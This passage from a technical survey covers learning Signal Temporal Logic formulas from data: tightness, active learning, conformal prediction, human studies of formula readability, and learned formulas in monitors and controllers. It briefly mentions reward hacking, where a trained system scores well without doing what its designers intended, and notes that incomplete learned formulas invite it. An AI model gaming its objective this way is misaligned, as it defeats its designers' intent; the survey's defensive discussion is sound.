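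One can also prefer the tightest fit to the positive examples, as TeLEx does. Wang and colleagues add this as a second stage of training, in which they adjust only the thresholds and keep the structure and time windows fixed. They use the TeLEx tightness score to move the robustness of satisfied formulas towards about 0.15, on measurements scaled from 0 to 1. On the ships, the upper quartile of robustness fell from 0.31 to 0.16. But each threshold applies to all ships, so tightening it for those that satisfy the formula by a wide margin makes others violate it. The share of ships that satisfied their own formula fell from 92.4 to 87.3 per cent, or to 75.7 per cent with a weaker penalty for lost satisfaction.

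Increasing the margin makes the formula less tight, as it did for the speed limit, so neither criterion is a neutral way to find the true formula.

In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) define a tight fit for linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), a simpler logic that describes the order of events without thresholds or time bounds. Without negative examples, the formula "true" fits everything. A formula that accepts only the given examples also fits, but it merely lists them. Roy and colleagues therefore set a maximum size and look for a formula within it that accepts all the examples, such that no other formula meeting these conditions accepts only some of the sequences it accepts. Several formulas can still meet this definition. In the speed example, G(speed < 31.1) and F(speed < 1) are equally long, and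 each accepts runs that the other rejects, so neither is tighter. Gold proved in 1967 that no method can guarantee that it will eventually identify such formulas from positive examples alone.

When several formulas fit the data equally well, prior knowledge can help choose between them. Wang and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Xu and others that uses prior knowledge to favour informative formulas. Fronda and Abbas suggest building known facts into the network, such as the normal range of a human heart rate, so that training can only add new constraints. They also judge formulas by whether they use sensible variables. For the heart data, the definition of the illness helps more than either error rate. Atrial fibrillation makes the rhythm irregular, so we would expect both sudden rises and sudden falls, but each formula captures only one of them.

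### Asking about a trajectory on which candidates disagree

If two formulas tie on the data, the most useful new example is one on which they disagree. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, built a learner that constructs such examples and asks a person to label them. It works for LTLf, not for STL:

1. The person, or "teacher", labels about ten sequences of events as acceptable or not.
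2. The program lists all formulas up to a certain size that agree with these labels.
3. It picks one formula as its hypothesis, compares it with a rival from the list, and computes a sequence on which the two disagree. If there is none, the two mean the same, and it drops the rival without asking anything.
4. The teacher labels the sequence. Either answer eliminates the hypothesis or the rival, along with every other formula on the list that disagrees with the label.
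5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until it can't tell any remaining formula apart from the hypothesis.

In one example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. The user wants every pickup to lead to a delivery, with no other pickup in between. At one point the program's hypothesis only requires a delivery after every pickup, so the program shows the user the sequence pickup, pickup, deliver, which satisfies it. The user rejects the sequence, which rules out the hypothesis.

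Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas with a simulated teacher. It found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 runs. When it could query any sequence, it needed 16.2 labels on average, including the first ten, although it sometimes generated over 5 million formulas. A shortcut that compared the hypothesis only with the three rivals closest to it in behaviour failed in 36 of 100 runs. The closest rivals were often equivalent to the hypothesis, so the program ran out of queries too early.

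The experiments also show how little a low error rate says about whether a formula is the intended one. In simulated environments such as a taxi game, where only some sequences can happen, Roy and Huang tried four ways of choosing the three rivals. Across all four, 135 of 320 runs returned a formula that was not equivalent to the target. Testing each on 60 random sequences exposed only 3 of them, and 300 sequences exposed 21. The rest had an estimated error of at most 0.2 per cent. (Some ties in these environments are harmless. "The passenger gets delivered" and "the taxi picks up the passenger and later delivers them" are different formulas, but no taxi ride can separate them.)

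For STL, Roy and Huang describe an earlier method by Linard and Tůmová (2020) that generates signals for a teacher to label and grows a decision tree from the labels. The teacher also has to judge how far the learned formula is from the intended one, which is hard for someone who can't write the intended formula. Linard and Tůmová showed convergence in experiments but did not prove it.

Distinguishing questions could help break many of the ties above. Someone who knows which trains have faulty brakes could classify a train that peaks at 37, and six such answers would narrow the gap between 34.3 and 39.8 to less than 0.1. A harbour master could likewise classify each invented ship in the table. But the approach depends on a person who knows the answers. The simulated teacher answered every question correctly, and the program knew the size of the target formula to within one symbol. When the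 teacher gave a wrong hint about the type of formula and the program used it to shorten the list, the success rate fell to between 54 and 74 per cent.

### Conformal prediction

Since 2025, several papers on STL learning have added conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a classifier's single predicted class with a set of classes. The set is guaranteed to contain the true class with a probability that the user chooses, called the coverage.

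The method needs labelled trajectories not used in training, called calibration trajectories, and a score that is high when a label fits a trajectory badly. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* uses −c·r, where c is the label (1 or −1) and r is the robustness. A trajectory with robustness 3 scores −3 if its label is 1 and 3 if its label is −1.

Suppose we have 99 calibration trajectories and accept an error rate of 10 per cent. We compute the score of each trajectory with its true label. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. For a new trajectory, we try both labels and keep each one whose score is at or below the threshold.

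This works because the new trajectory comes from the same source as the calibration trajectories. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. An error of 0.5 per cent requires at least 199 calibration trajectories. With only 99, the method would need the 100th smallest calibration score, which does not exist, so every set would have to contain both classes.

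Under the formula G(speed < 33.5), a run that peaks at 30 has robustness 3.5. With a threshold of 0.4, the prediction set keeps the label "normal", which scores −3.5, and drops "faulty", which scores 3.5. A run that peaks at 33.3 has robustness 0.2, so the labels score −0.2 and 0.2 and the set keeps both, which shows the user that the classification is uncertain. With a threshold of −0.5, the set for this second run would be empty.

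The guarantee holds for any formula, however bad. For example, G(speed < 500) is true of every run, so if half the runs are faulty, it misclassifies that half. The sets still contain the true class 90 per cent of the time, because most faulty runs get a set with both classes. Coverage therefore does not measure the quality of the formula. The size of the sets is a better measure, since a formula that separates the classes well gets sets with a single class even at a strict target. But formulas with equal accuracy can also have sets of equal size. If a formula classifies all the calibration trajectories correctly, all their scores are negative, so the threshold is negative and no set can contain both classes. If all three ship formulas made no errors on the calibration ships, none would produce a set with both classes and each would have 90 per cent coverage, but they would still disagree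 about a ship that stops at x = 36.

*Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* brings the method into training. Its program, TLICP, extends TLINet and scores a label by where the trajectory falls relative to a margin m, the smallest distance from zero among correctly classified trajectories:

- 0 if the trajectory is on the right side by at least m,
- 1 if it is within m of zero,
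- a larger number if it is on the wrong side by more than m.

Changing the units multiplies the robustness and the margin by the same factor, so the scores stay the same. For each possible label, the program computes a p-value, which is the share of calibration trajectories that fit their own labels at least as badly as the new trajectory fits that label, counting the new trajectory as one of them. If 4 of 99 do, the p-value is 5/100, and the program rejects the label at a 10 per cent error target. Training raises the p-value of the true label and lowers that of the false one. It sets aside half of each batch for calibration and replaces the steps in the score with smooth functions. The guarantee comes from using the exact method after training.

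The tests used two block-placing tasks from a simulated robot benchmark called VIMA, with 2,000 trajectories each, of which 400 were for testing.

| Task | TLINet alone | TLICP | Smallest error target with one class per set, TLICP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | MCR 0.0125 | MCR 0.0050 | 0.5% |
| Two blocks in order | MCR 0.0538 | MCR 0.0218 | 1% |

On the single-block task, the improvement is three trajectories out of 400. CONFTR, an older way of training with conformal prediction, requires choosing the error target in advance, and its MCR on this task ranged from 0.0075 to 0.0475 depending on the target. TLICP does not require this choice, and it drew a tighter box around the basket than most of the alternatives. But TLICP also produced the two-block formula that leaves out block B, so training with conformal prediction did not recover the full task.

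### New conditions and many classes

Formulas that fit the data equally well are most likely to disagree on trajectories from new conditions. The calibration trajectories also no longer represent the new ones, so the guarantee fails. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* assumes that the rule for labelling trajectories stays the same. It refines the formula on some new trajectories, then calibrates on old ones, giving more weight to those that resemble the new setting. It sets the threshold so that scores at or below it carry 90 per cent of the total weight.

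Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 9 of 99 trajectories have weight 10 and the others weight 1, the effective sample size is 180²/990, or about 33. The guarantee also requires the exact weights, but in practice the program has to estimate them.

In the experiments on ships and block placing, weighted and ordinary calibration gave nearly the same results. Refining the formula made more difference, as the refined formulas had smaller sets at the same coverage. For the ships, the refined formula was

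F[25,26](x ≤ 38.6) and G[11,12](y ≥ 24.1)

It has the same structure as the three TLINet formulas but checks x around the middle of the recording instead of near the end. A ship that passes x = 38.6 at step 25 and then turns back to sea could satisfy it. The new data helped in choosing numbers that suit the new conditions, but did not show that these numbers define normal behaviour.

With many classes, good average coverage can hide a class that fares badly. If six of seven equally common classes have 97 per cent coverage and the last has 46 per cent, the average is still about 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in their data when they used one threshold for all classes, and corrected it by computing a separate threshold for each class from that class's own calibration trajectories. For the score, they reuse the total that their program minimises to pick a class. The target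 was 90 per cent:

| Data | Lowest coverage of any class, one threshold | Lowest coverage of any class, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Ships, 3 classes | 79.4% | about 92% |
| Artificial, 7 classes | 46.0% | 87.2% |
| Robot arm, 12 classes | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Two of the results are still below 90 per cent because the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, and any particular set can give a slightly lower result. The robot arm data have only 456 calibration trajectories for twelve classes, or about 38 each. Separate thresholds also made the prediction sets for these data larger, with 1.25 classes on average instead of 1.13.

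Wang and colleagues state that the guarantee applies to the label, not to whether a trajectory satisfies its formula. The rotating-movement class gets the same 90 per cent guarantee as any other, although its formula rejects every rotating movement in the test data.

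## Whether people can read the learned formulas

When several formulas fit the data equally well, someone who knows the system has to choose between them. That person must understand which trajectories each formula would accept. Many papers in this field call their formulas interpretable, which implies that people can understand them this well.

### The claim and how researchers measure it

The usual argument that people can read STL formulas is that every symbol has a fixed meaning and every number is a threshold or a time, so anyone can put a formula into words. Ferfoglia and colleagues write that STL avoids the vagueness of natural language but is still easy to translate into it.

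Instead of testing this on readers, researchers usually measure the formula:

| Measure | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Number of predicates or parts | Kong and colleagues' search, which adds a cost for each predicate; TLINet's sparsity penalty |
| Number of symbols | Enumeration by length; STELLE, which also counts the distinct variables |
| Depth of the tree | Bombara's decision trees; the shallow boosted trees of Aasi and colleagues |

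Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, call the preference for shallow trees a reasonable heuristic but say there is no evidence that it helps readers. They also searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mention temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparent", and found 38. Of these, 25 claimed that people can interpret formal specifications, meaning requirements written in logic. Three of the 25 cited social science research to support their method, but none built that research into an algorithm. None of the 25 had anyone other than its authors interpret a specification.

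Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) argue in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* that six papers show a program can learn formulas but provide no evidence that people understand them. The six include the papers that introduced NN-TLI and used it for imitation learning.

### Judging whether a formula guarantees a win

Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment. They showed 62 adults a series of positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to avoid the red players, reach a flag and bring it home. Each position came with an STL specification that limited the plans blue could follow, and participants had to choose one of three answers:

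- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

A specification that requires blue to fetch the flag and return is invalid if it also allows a route right past a red player.

Participants completed a tutorial with practice questions and feedback. Each then judged 30 cases drawn from a pool of 60 and received a small payment for every correct answer. The specifications appeared as raw formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees.

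Participants scored 13.6 out of 30 on average, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would give 33 per cent. But half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would give about 15 correct answers, more than the average participant got.

Participants tended to answer "valid", and they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although the question was about all plans. This error is dangerous in a safety check because people overlook ways the system can fail.

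On average, participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, with a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Familiarity was weakly correlated with higher scores (rank correlation 0.28).

The format made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English text. That version spelled out every symbol, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols and 2 to 4 levels of nesting. Participants gave wrong answers slightly more often on the longer and more deeply nested ones, but neither length nor nesting had a significant effect.

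### Having people construct examples

Hurley, Siu and colleagues tried to make participants consider more than one plan. In their game, a single robot has to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. The specifications used words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols.

A control group answered directly, while the other two groups had to draw trajectories first. To answer "valid", they needed three trajectories that satisfied the specification and won, and to answer "invalid", they needed one that satisfied it and lost. For one of these groups, a program rejected any trajectory that violated the specification.

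| Group | Participants, without those who gave up | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13 | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing trajectories, unchecked | 15 | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing trajectories, checked | 15 | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The groups did not differ significantly, even though drawing roughly doubled the time. With groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect only gains of about 16 points or more, so it does not rule out a modest benefit. It also lasted only one session, whereas Hurley and colleagues note that many studies of this teaching method find benefits over a semester or more.

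In the unchecked group, 34 per cent of the trajectories people drew violated the specification they were meant to satisfy. Some missed a time limit by one step, while others ignored whole parts of the specification. In the checked group, the program rejected 108 of 506 trajectories.

Some mistakes came from faulty reasoning rather than misreading. When a specification was invalid, participants who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn trajectories that satisfied it than those who answered correctly. They understood the specification well enough to find winning examples, but then concluded that it always led to a win. One participant described a better approach, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught and check whether it could do so while satisfying the specification.

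The 45 and 65 per cent averages are not directly comparable, because the first study offered three answers and the second only two. Random guessing would give 33 and 50 per cent, so the averages are 12 and 15 points above chance. Hurley and colleagues also used longer specifications and excluded people who gave up. In their study, accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so the bias towards "valid" may depend on the setting.

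### Misconceptions about temporal logic

Other studies have looked at linear temporal logic (LTL), which lacks STL's thresholds and time bounds. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students taking a logic course and researchers who had used LTL before. In the main student survey, 23 per cent of the translations from LTL into English were wrong, as were 47 per cent of those from English into LTL. The researchers' error rates were 15 and 28 per cent.

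A follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, included LTLf, whose finite sequences are closer to the recordings used with STL. The table shows the share of wrong answers on three tasks. "Matching" means deciding whether a given sequence satisfies a formula.

| Group | Matching | Describing a formula in English | Writing a formula |
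|---|---|---|---|
| Students on an LTLf course, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students on the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Mostly attendees of an LTLf research symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Embedded-systems students, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups did not all answer the same questions, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But every group found matching easiest and writing hardest.

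Many of the mistakes involved "until", which most programs that learn STL formulas leave out. Others could also affect readers of learned formulas:

- **Expecting "always" where there is none.** Some people read G(if x then y) as if y had to stay true from then on.
- **Expecting F to pick the first opportunity.** Some people thought F(G(red)) was true only if the light stayed on from the first time it came on. A reader with this idea would misunderstand the settling formula F[0,600] G[0,300](\|x\| < 1). The signal may come within 1 of zero, leave again and settle later.
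- **Forgetting what comes before.** Asked for a formula that means "red is on exactly once", some people wrote that red is on at some point and never again afterwards. This allows red to come on any number of times before that point.

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) later reported 2,261 answers from about 254 users of an online tutor, of which 23 per cent were wrong. The tutor chooses questions that target each user's weak points, so this is not the error rate of a typical reader. The most common mistake was to assume an "always" that was not there, which accounted for 29 per cent of the wrong answers. In another 24 per cent, people thought a formula was stronger than it was in some other way. Both mistakes lead people to think that a formula rules out more than it does, which fits the bias towards "valid" in the capture-the-flag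 study.

Researchers who develop STL learners have made similar mistakes with their own formulas. Liang and colleagues read G, the "always" operator, as "eventually" in their harbour formula, and Fronda and Abbas misread the heart formula that rejects every recording.

Translating a formula into English can also introduce misunderstandings. *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, by Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, examines standard English sentences that each have an exact formal meaning, such as "if R holds, then S holds after 1 time unit". A reader could take this to mean that S holds exactly one unit later, or from then on. Siu and colleagues also cite studies by Vinter and others of computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. When a specification referred to real things, these readers relied on what they knew about those things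 instead of the logic. The same could happen to a reader who knows that one half of the ship formula means "reaches the port".

### How far the results apply to learned formulas

Many learned formulas are shorter than the specifications in these experiments. One natural way to count symbols is to include every operator, variable, comparison sign and number. Another is to count each whole predicate as one symbol and ignore the time bounds. Both methods count repeated symbols each time they appear.

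| Formula | Every symbol | Operators and predicates only |
|---|---|---|
| Waves, TLINet: G[0,31] F[8,20](y < −0.08) | 9 | 3 |
| Ships, TLINet: one F and one G | 13 | 5 |
| Formula from a paper by Aasi and colleagues, quoted by Siu and colleagues | 28 | 12 |
| Robot with a box and an obstacle, TLINet | 37 | 17 |
| Ships, Bombara's tree with six different parts | 57 | 25 |

On either count, the wave formula and the short ship formula are below the range of 17 to 49 that Siu and colleagues tested, while the robot formula and the tree are within the range of at least one of the two experiments. Low accuracy is therefore a direct concern for tree formulas and more elaborate TLINet formulas. No human study described here tested STL formulas as short as the wave formula and the short ship formula.

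Short formulas may well be easier to read. The finding that length had no significant effect applies only to the lengths tested, and average accuracy was so low that other difficulties may have hidden an effect, as Siu and colleagues acknowledge. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) gives another reason for optimism. People without training in logic used an interface to write LTLf queries about an agent's behaviour and understood the results, though some struggled with parts of the syntax.

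Whether short formulas are easier also depends on what a reader wants to do with them:

**Putting the formula into words.** Trained readers made mistakes in about 15 to 25 per cent of LTL and LTLf formulas. A formula with two parts and no nesting should cause fewer mistakes, although Liang and colleagues made their mistake on such a formula.

Predicting the verdict on a trajectory was the easiest task in the LTLf study. In practice, it is also where people are needed least, because a computer can calculate the verdict exactly.

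A computer can't detect what a formula leaves out without a separate statement of what the user wants. Both STL experiments tested whether people can detect such omissions, and accuracy was low in both.

A shorter formula makes the first two tasks easier but may leave out more. TLINet's ship formula has no condition between steps 17 and 54, so a ship could veer towards the island then and still count as normal if it reached the port in time. The formula from Aasi and colleagues checks only steps 470 to 491. The formula for putting two blocks in a basket doesn't mention the second block. These formulas are easy to read, but to notice the gaps a reader has to think about what they leave out.

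Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show people trajectories that only just satisfy the formula. These would help a reader judge the thresholds, but they might not show that the formula is missing a condition. For example, a ship that veers towards the island at step 30 can satisfy the formula by a wide margin. It would be more useful to search for accepted trajectories that look very different from the normal examples.

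Siu and colleagues propose asking people to choose between several specifications rather than judge whether one is valid, so that a habit of saying yes can't affect the result. For learned formulas, a program could show the reader two that fit the data equally well and a trajectory that satisfies only one of them.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Neither STL experiment used learned classifiers or included a group that worked without a formula, so the two experiments can't show whether a formula helps people more than a set of examples would.

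The researchers would simulate a few systems for which they know the correct requirement, such as a car that must stay below a speed limit and also stop. They would train several learners on labelled recordings and select formulas of 3 to about 60 symbols. Half of the formulas would capture the whole requirement, and the rest would classify the recordings equally well but leave part of it out, as the two-block formula does. Both halves would need the same mix of lengths so that participants couldn't use length as a clue.

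The participants would be engineers who know this kind of system and have had an hour or so of training in STL. They would be divided into three groups:

1. The first group sees only the formula.
2. The second sees the formula and some trajectories on which it disagrees with a rival formula.
3. The third sees no formula, only recordings and how the classifier labelled them.

Another group could get the formula with a plain English explanation. *Augmenting, Not Replacing* (Halili, Spoletini and Grubb, 2025) reports a similar classroom study for LTL, in which students interpreted formulas with and without descriptions written by a language model.

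All participants would predict whether the classifier accepts each new recording, then judge whether every recording it accepts meets the written requirement. Those who answer no would draw an accepted recording that violates the requirement. The groups given a formula would also choose the correct description of it from two options. Each question would have two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

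*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) offers a useful way to write further questions. Its participants judged statements about explanations of machine learning models. Some statements could be checked from the explanation, and others concerned information it did not specify. For the ship formula, a statement of the second kind would be "an accepted ship is far from the island at step 30". Questions of this kind would need a third answer, "the formula does not determine this", and a separate score.

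The researchers should report accuracy separately for complete and incomplete formulas, because a participant who always answers yes would get half the questions right. If scores vary as much as in the study by Hurley and colleagues, about 36 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference. With the larger variation that Siu and colleagues found, the study would need about 63 per group.

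If people given a short formula noticed omissions more often than people given only examples, the claim of interpretability would hold for the use that matters most in safety checks. If they described formulas and predicted verdicts well but did not notice more omissions, the formulas would be readable, but people could not rely on reading to approve them. If the people given only examples did just as well on every task, the formula's main remaining advantage over a recurrent network would be that other software can use it.

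## Learned formulas inside controllers

An engineer can use a learned formula as a monitor, a constraint or an objective. A monitor evaluates the formula while the system runs and raises an alarm when the system violates it or is about to. A planner can treat the formula as a constraint and minimize its own objective over the plans that satisfy it. A controller can also choose its inputs to maximize the formula's robustness value.

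A monitor only sees what the system would do anyway. If the system keeps behaving as it did in the training data, the MCR on held-out recordings is a fair forecast of the monitor's errors. A planner or controller chooses trajectories because of the formula, and they may look like nothing in the data. TLINet's ship formula shows what can happen:

F[55,60](x < 25.89) and G[0,16](y > 23.77)

A planner that minimises fuel under this constraint could hold y at 23.8 until step 16 and then take the shortest route to port, even across the island. A controller that maximises robustness would push y up during the first 16 steps and x down near the end, as long as both margins grow. A normal ship whose y stays at 25 or above and whose x gets down to 24 has a robustness of 1.23. A ship that keeps y at 60 and then reaches x = 0 has a robustness of 25.89, even if x = 0 is on land.

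*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), recommends formal specifications partly as a remedy for reward hacking, in which a trained system scores well without doing what its designers intended. A learned formula that omits some requirements can cause the same problem.

### Monitors that predict a violation

Sometimes engineers know the safety rule but the machine cannot check it. A simulator knows the exact distance between two cars, whereas a car on the road has only its camera, its radar and its own speed and steering. Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, learn a second formula that uses only measurements available on board and predicts whether the car will break the known rule. Prediction of this kind is also a topic of Nesterini's doctoral thesis,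 *Specification Mining for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025). The method works as follows:

1. Simulate many runs, recording both the true state and the on-board measurements.
2. Check the true state against the known rule and label each run safe or unsafe.
3. Cut the last h steps from the on-board recordings, so that the formula has to recognise trouble h steps in advance.
4. Search for a formula that separates the shortened recordings, using simulated annealing. The user supplies a grammar that lists which formulas are allowed.
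5. Repeat the search and use the robustness of the resulting formulas to combine them into one monitor.

Unsafe runs are rare, so the misclassification rate (MCR) is a poor guide to a formula's quality. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs are unsafe. A formula that misses 10 of them and raises 5 false alarms has an MCR of 0.015, while one that misses 1 and raises 60 false alarms has an MCR of 0.061. If a missed violation counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, the weighted totals are 205 and 80, so the formula with the higher MCR is much better. Nesterini and colleagues therefore weight the two kinds of error separately.

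No formula can classify every run correctly if a safe run and an unsafe run produce the same sensor readings. In two studies of automated driving, the combined monitors were compact and more accurate than existing methods, whereas an earlier method produced decision trees with hundreds of nodes.

Because the true rule is known, the engineer can simulate more runs and count how often the learned formula and the true rule classify a run differently. This check still depends on the simulator producing the dangerous situations that occur on real roads. It is unavailable when the learned formula is the only statement of the requirement.

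*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) uses a given formula instead of learning one. Its monitor predicts the system's next states, computes the formula's robustness on the prediction, and raises an alarm if the robustness falls below a threshold. The monitor keeps adjusting the threshold based on its recent errors, so it can adapt when conditions change.

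### Advice for a human operator

Xu, Saha and colleagues (2018) used learned formulas as constraints in *Advisory Temporal Logic Inference and Controller Design for Semiautonomous Robots*. Each piece of advice consists of two formulas. One describes a motion, such as reaching a region between 4 and 8 seconds from the start, and the other describes the surroundings in which that motion is a good idea. A decision tree learns both formulas from successful and failed attempts, using six small templates such as "always stay out of this region" and "get to this region and stay there for a while".

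The controller looks for the lowest-effort inputs that satisfy the motion formula. The operator can switch it on and off. It also switches itself on when the robot is about to break a learned safety rule, and off when it finds no way to satisfy the advice.

In a simulator, a robot on a powered wheelchair base had to fetch a bottle from a shelf within 24 seconds while two moving obstacles headed towards it. Xu and colleagues learned advice for this task from 30 attempts by a human operator, 19 of which succeeded. Depending on where the faster obstacle was, the advice was either to go straight for the bottle or to drive somewhere else first, which drew the obstacles away from the shelf.

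For control, it mattered how tightly the formulas described the regions. Xu and colleagues added a term to the training objective that favours small target regions and large forbidden ones, with a weight λ. They then tested the advice in 30 new attempts for each setting:

| λ | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 8 | 57% |

With λ = 0 the target regions were too large. A large region can separate successes from failures, but a planner may aim for a part of it that no successful operator used. With λ = 8 some regions were so small that they fitted only the training attempts.

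Xu and colleagues then added the new attempts to the data and refined the formulas. After two rounds, the success rate was 90 per cent. The two rules that kept the robot out of a square around each obstacle were written by hand rather than learned.

They also tested the method on real quadrotors. One had to intercept another, which was trying to fly through a window and return. Two people demonstrated 20 attempts with a joystick, 8 of them successful. After training and one round of refinement, the success rate was 95 per cent. The quadrotors flew at no more than 0.25 metres per second in a test area.

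### Training a formula and a controller against each other

Liu and colleagues use the learned formula as an objective. The positive examples are recordings of an expert. Good negative examples are harder to get, because no one can record every way to go wrong. A dataset might include cars that run a red light but none that stop far short of the junction or keep braking and accelerating.

The solution resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fakes and another learns to detect them. Here the detector is NN-TLI, the predecessor of TLINet, and the other network is a recurrent one that controls the robot.

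1. Train NN-TLI to separate the expert's trajectories from the negative ones, which gives a formula.
2. Train the controller to maximise the formula's average robustness. The robot's equations of motion are known and differentiable, so the gradient can pass from the robustness back to the controller.
3. Run the controller, label its trajectories as negative, add them to the data and return to step 1.
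4. Stop when no formula can separate the controller from the expert without errors.

If the data contain only expert trajectories, an untrained controller supplies the first negative examples.

In the first test, a simulated wheeled robot goes to region A or region B, then to region C, and always avoids an obstacle. Liu and colleagues collected 300 demonstrations of 20 steps and gave NN-TLI the robot's distance to the centre of each region and of the obstacle. After four rounds the formula was

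(F[2,14](d_A < 1.5) or F[4,12](d_B < 0.86)) and F[12,20](d_C < 0.69)

where d_A, d_B and d_C are the distances to the regions. The obstacle is missing. Liu and colleagues explain that the formula could classify the data without it and that their training favours simple formulas.

They report that the final controller completed the task. If it had kept driving through the obstacle, NN-TLI could have used those trajectories to distinguish it from the expert in the next round. But training only exposes gaps in the formula that the current controller uses. If someone trained a new controller on the formula for other starting points, the formula would not require it to avoid the obstacle.

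The controller also chose region B from every starting point, although the expert used both A and B. Going to A from some starting points would not have raised the controller's robustness. A reader can still see both options in the formula, but not by watching the controller.

The second test used the driving simulator Carla. A car approaches a crosswalk in fog, and another car in the next lane blocks its view of any pedestrian. The first car has to infer from the other car's behaviour whether someone is crossing. The 800 trajectories consisted of 200 good and 200 bad ones with a pedestrian, and the same numbers without.

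After the first round, the car drove so fast that, when there was a pedestrian, it stopped a long way in front of the other car, which could be dangerous. The original data contained no such mistake. Once the controller's own trajectories had joined the negative examples, the formula acquired a speed limit of 5.55. After three rounds it was

(G[45,47](other > 2.35) and G[20,57](own > 1.31) and G[24,46](own < 5.55))
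or (F[42,55](other < 2.94) and F[20,57](own < 0.01) and G[24,46](own < 5.55))

where "own" and "other" are the speeds of the two cars. Liu and colleagues read it as a rule: if the other car keeps going, keep going, and if it slows down, come to a full stop.

In the data, the other car always satisfies exactly one of the two conditions on its speed, but that need not hold elsewhere. If the other car is still moving at step 47 and brakes for a pedestrian at step 50, both conditions are true and the formula accepts a car that drives on. The formula contains speeds but no positions, so it also accepts a car that stops at step 20 and then continues over the crosswalk.

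### Changing a rule by hand

Since the learned formula is in STL, Liu and colleagues could add a rule of their own with "and":

G[0,57]((own ≤ 10) and (own > −1))

They then imagined roadworks with a speed limit of 4. The expert's own trajectories broke this limit, so it could not have been learned from them. Liu and colleagues changed the 10 to a 4 and retrained only the controller, which then kept to the new limit and the learned rules. A controller that copies the expert's actions has no such number to change, so the engineer would need new demonstrations. The number they changed was in a rule they had written themselves, so the experiment shows that learned and hand-written rules combine easily. This is a different benefit from people being able to understand the learned rules.

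Both tests were in simulation, and Liu and colleagues show sample trajectories instead of success rates. The method needs known equations of motion. For the car they used a simple model with only position and speed, and in Carla a built-in controller had to follow the learned controller's output. During training, the other car's movements come from the recordings, so that car never reacts to the learning car.

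Training also does not guarantee that the controller satisfies the formula, because it maximises average robustness. If nine starting points give a robustness of 0.5 and one gives −1, the average is 0.35, even though the controller violates the formula from one of them. *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) corrects such violations with an extra adaptation step while the controller runs. *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (2023) switches to a backup controller instead. These corrections help the controller satisfy its formula, but they do not add requirements that the formula omits.

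### Learning preferences within a fixed rule

One can also write the whole rule by hand and learn only which permitted behaviours people prefer. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) does this with weighted STL, which multiplies the robustness of each part of a formula by a positive weight.

As an example, take the rule (speed < 34) and (gap > 10) and three cars:

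| Car | Speed margin | Gap margin | Robustness, weights 1 and 1 | Robustness, weights 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| C | 10 | −1 | −1 | −0.3 |

With equal weights, B ranks above A. Lowering the weight of the gap to 0.3 reverses the order, to match a passenger who prefers A. No positive weights can rank C above the others, because C breaks the rule and its robustness stays negative.

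Eight people each compared 50 pairs of legal simulated drives for each of two situations, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. Weights learned from 35 of the pairs predicted the choices in the other 15 about as well as two standard preference-learning methods. Their accuracy was 77 per cent for the stop sign (against 76 and 77 for the standard methods) and 91 per cent for the crossing (against 88 and 89).

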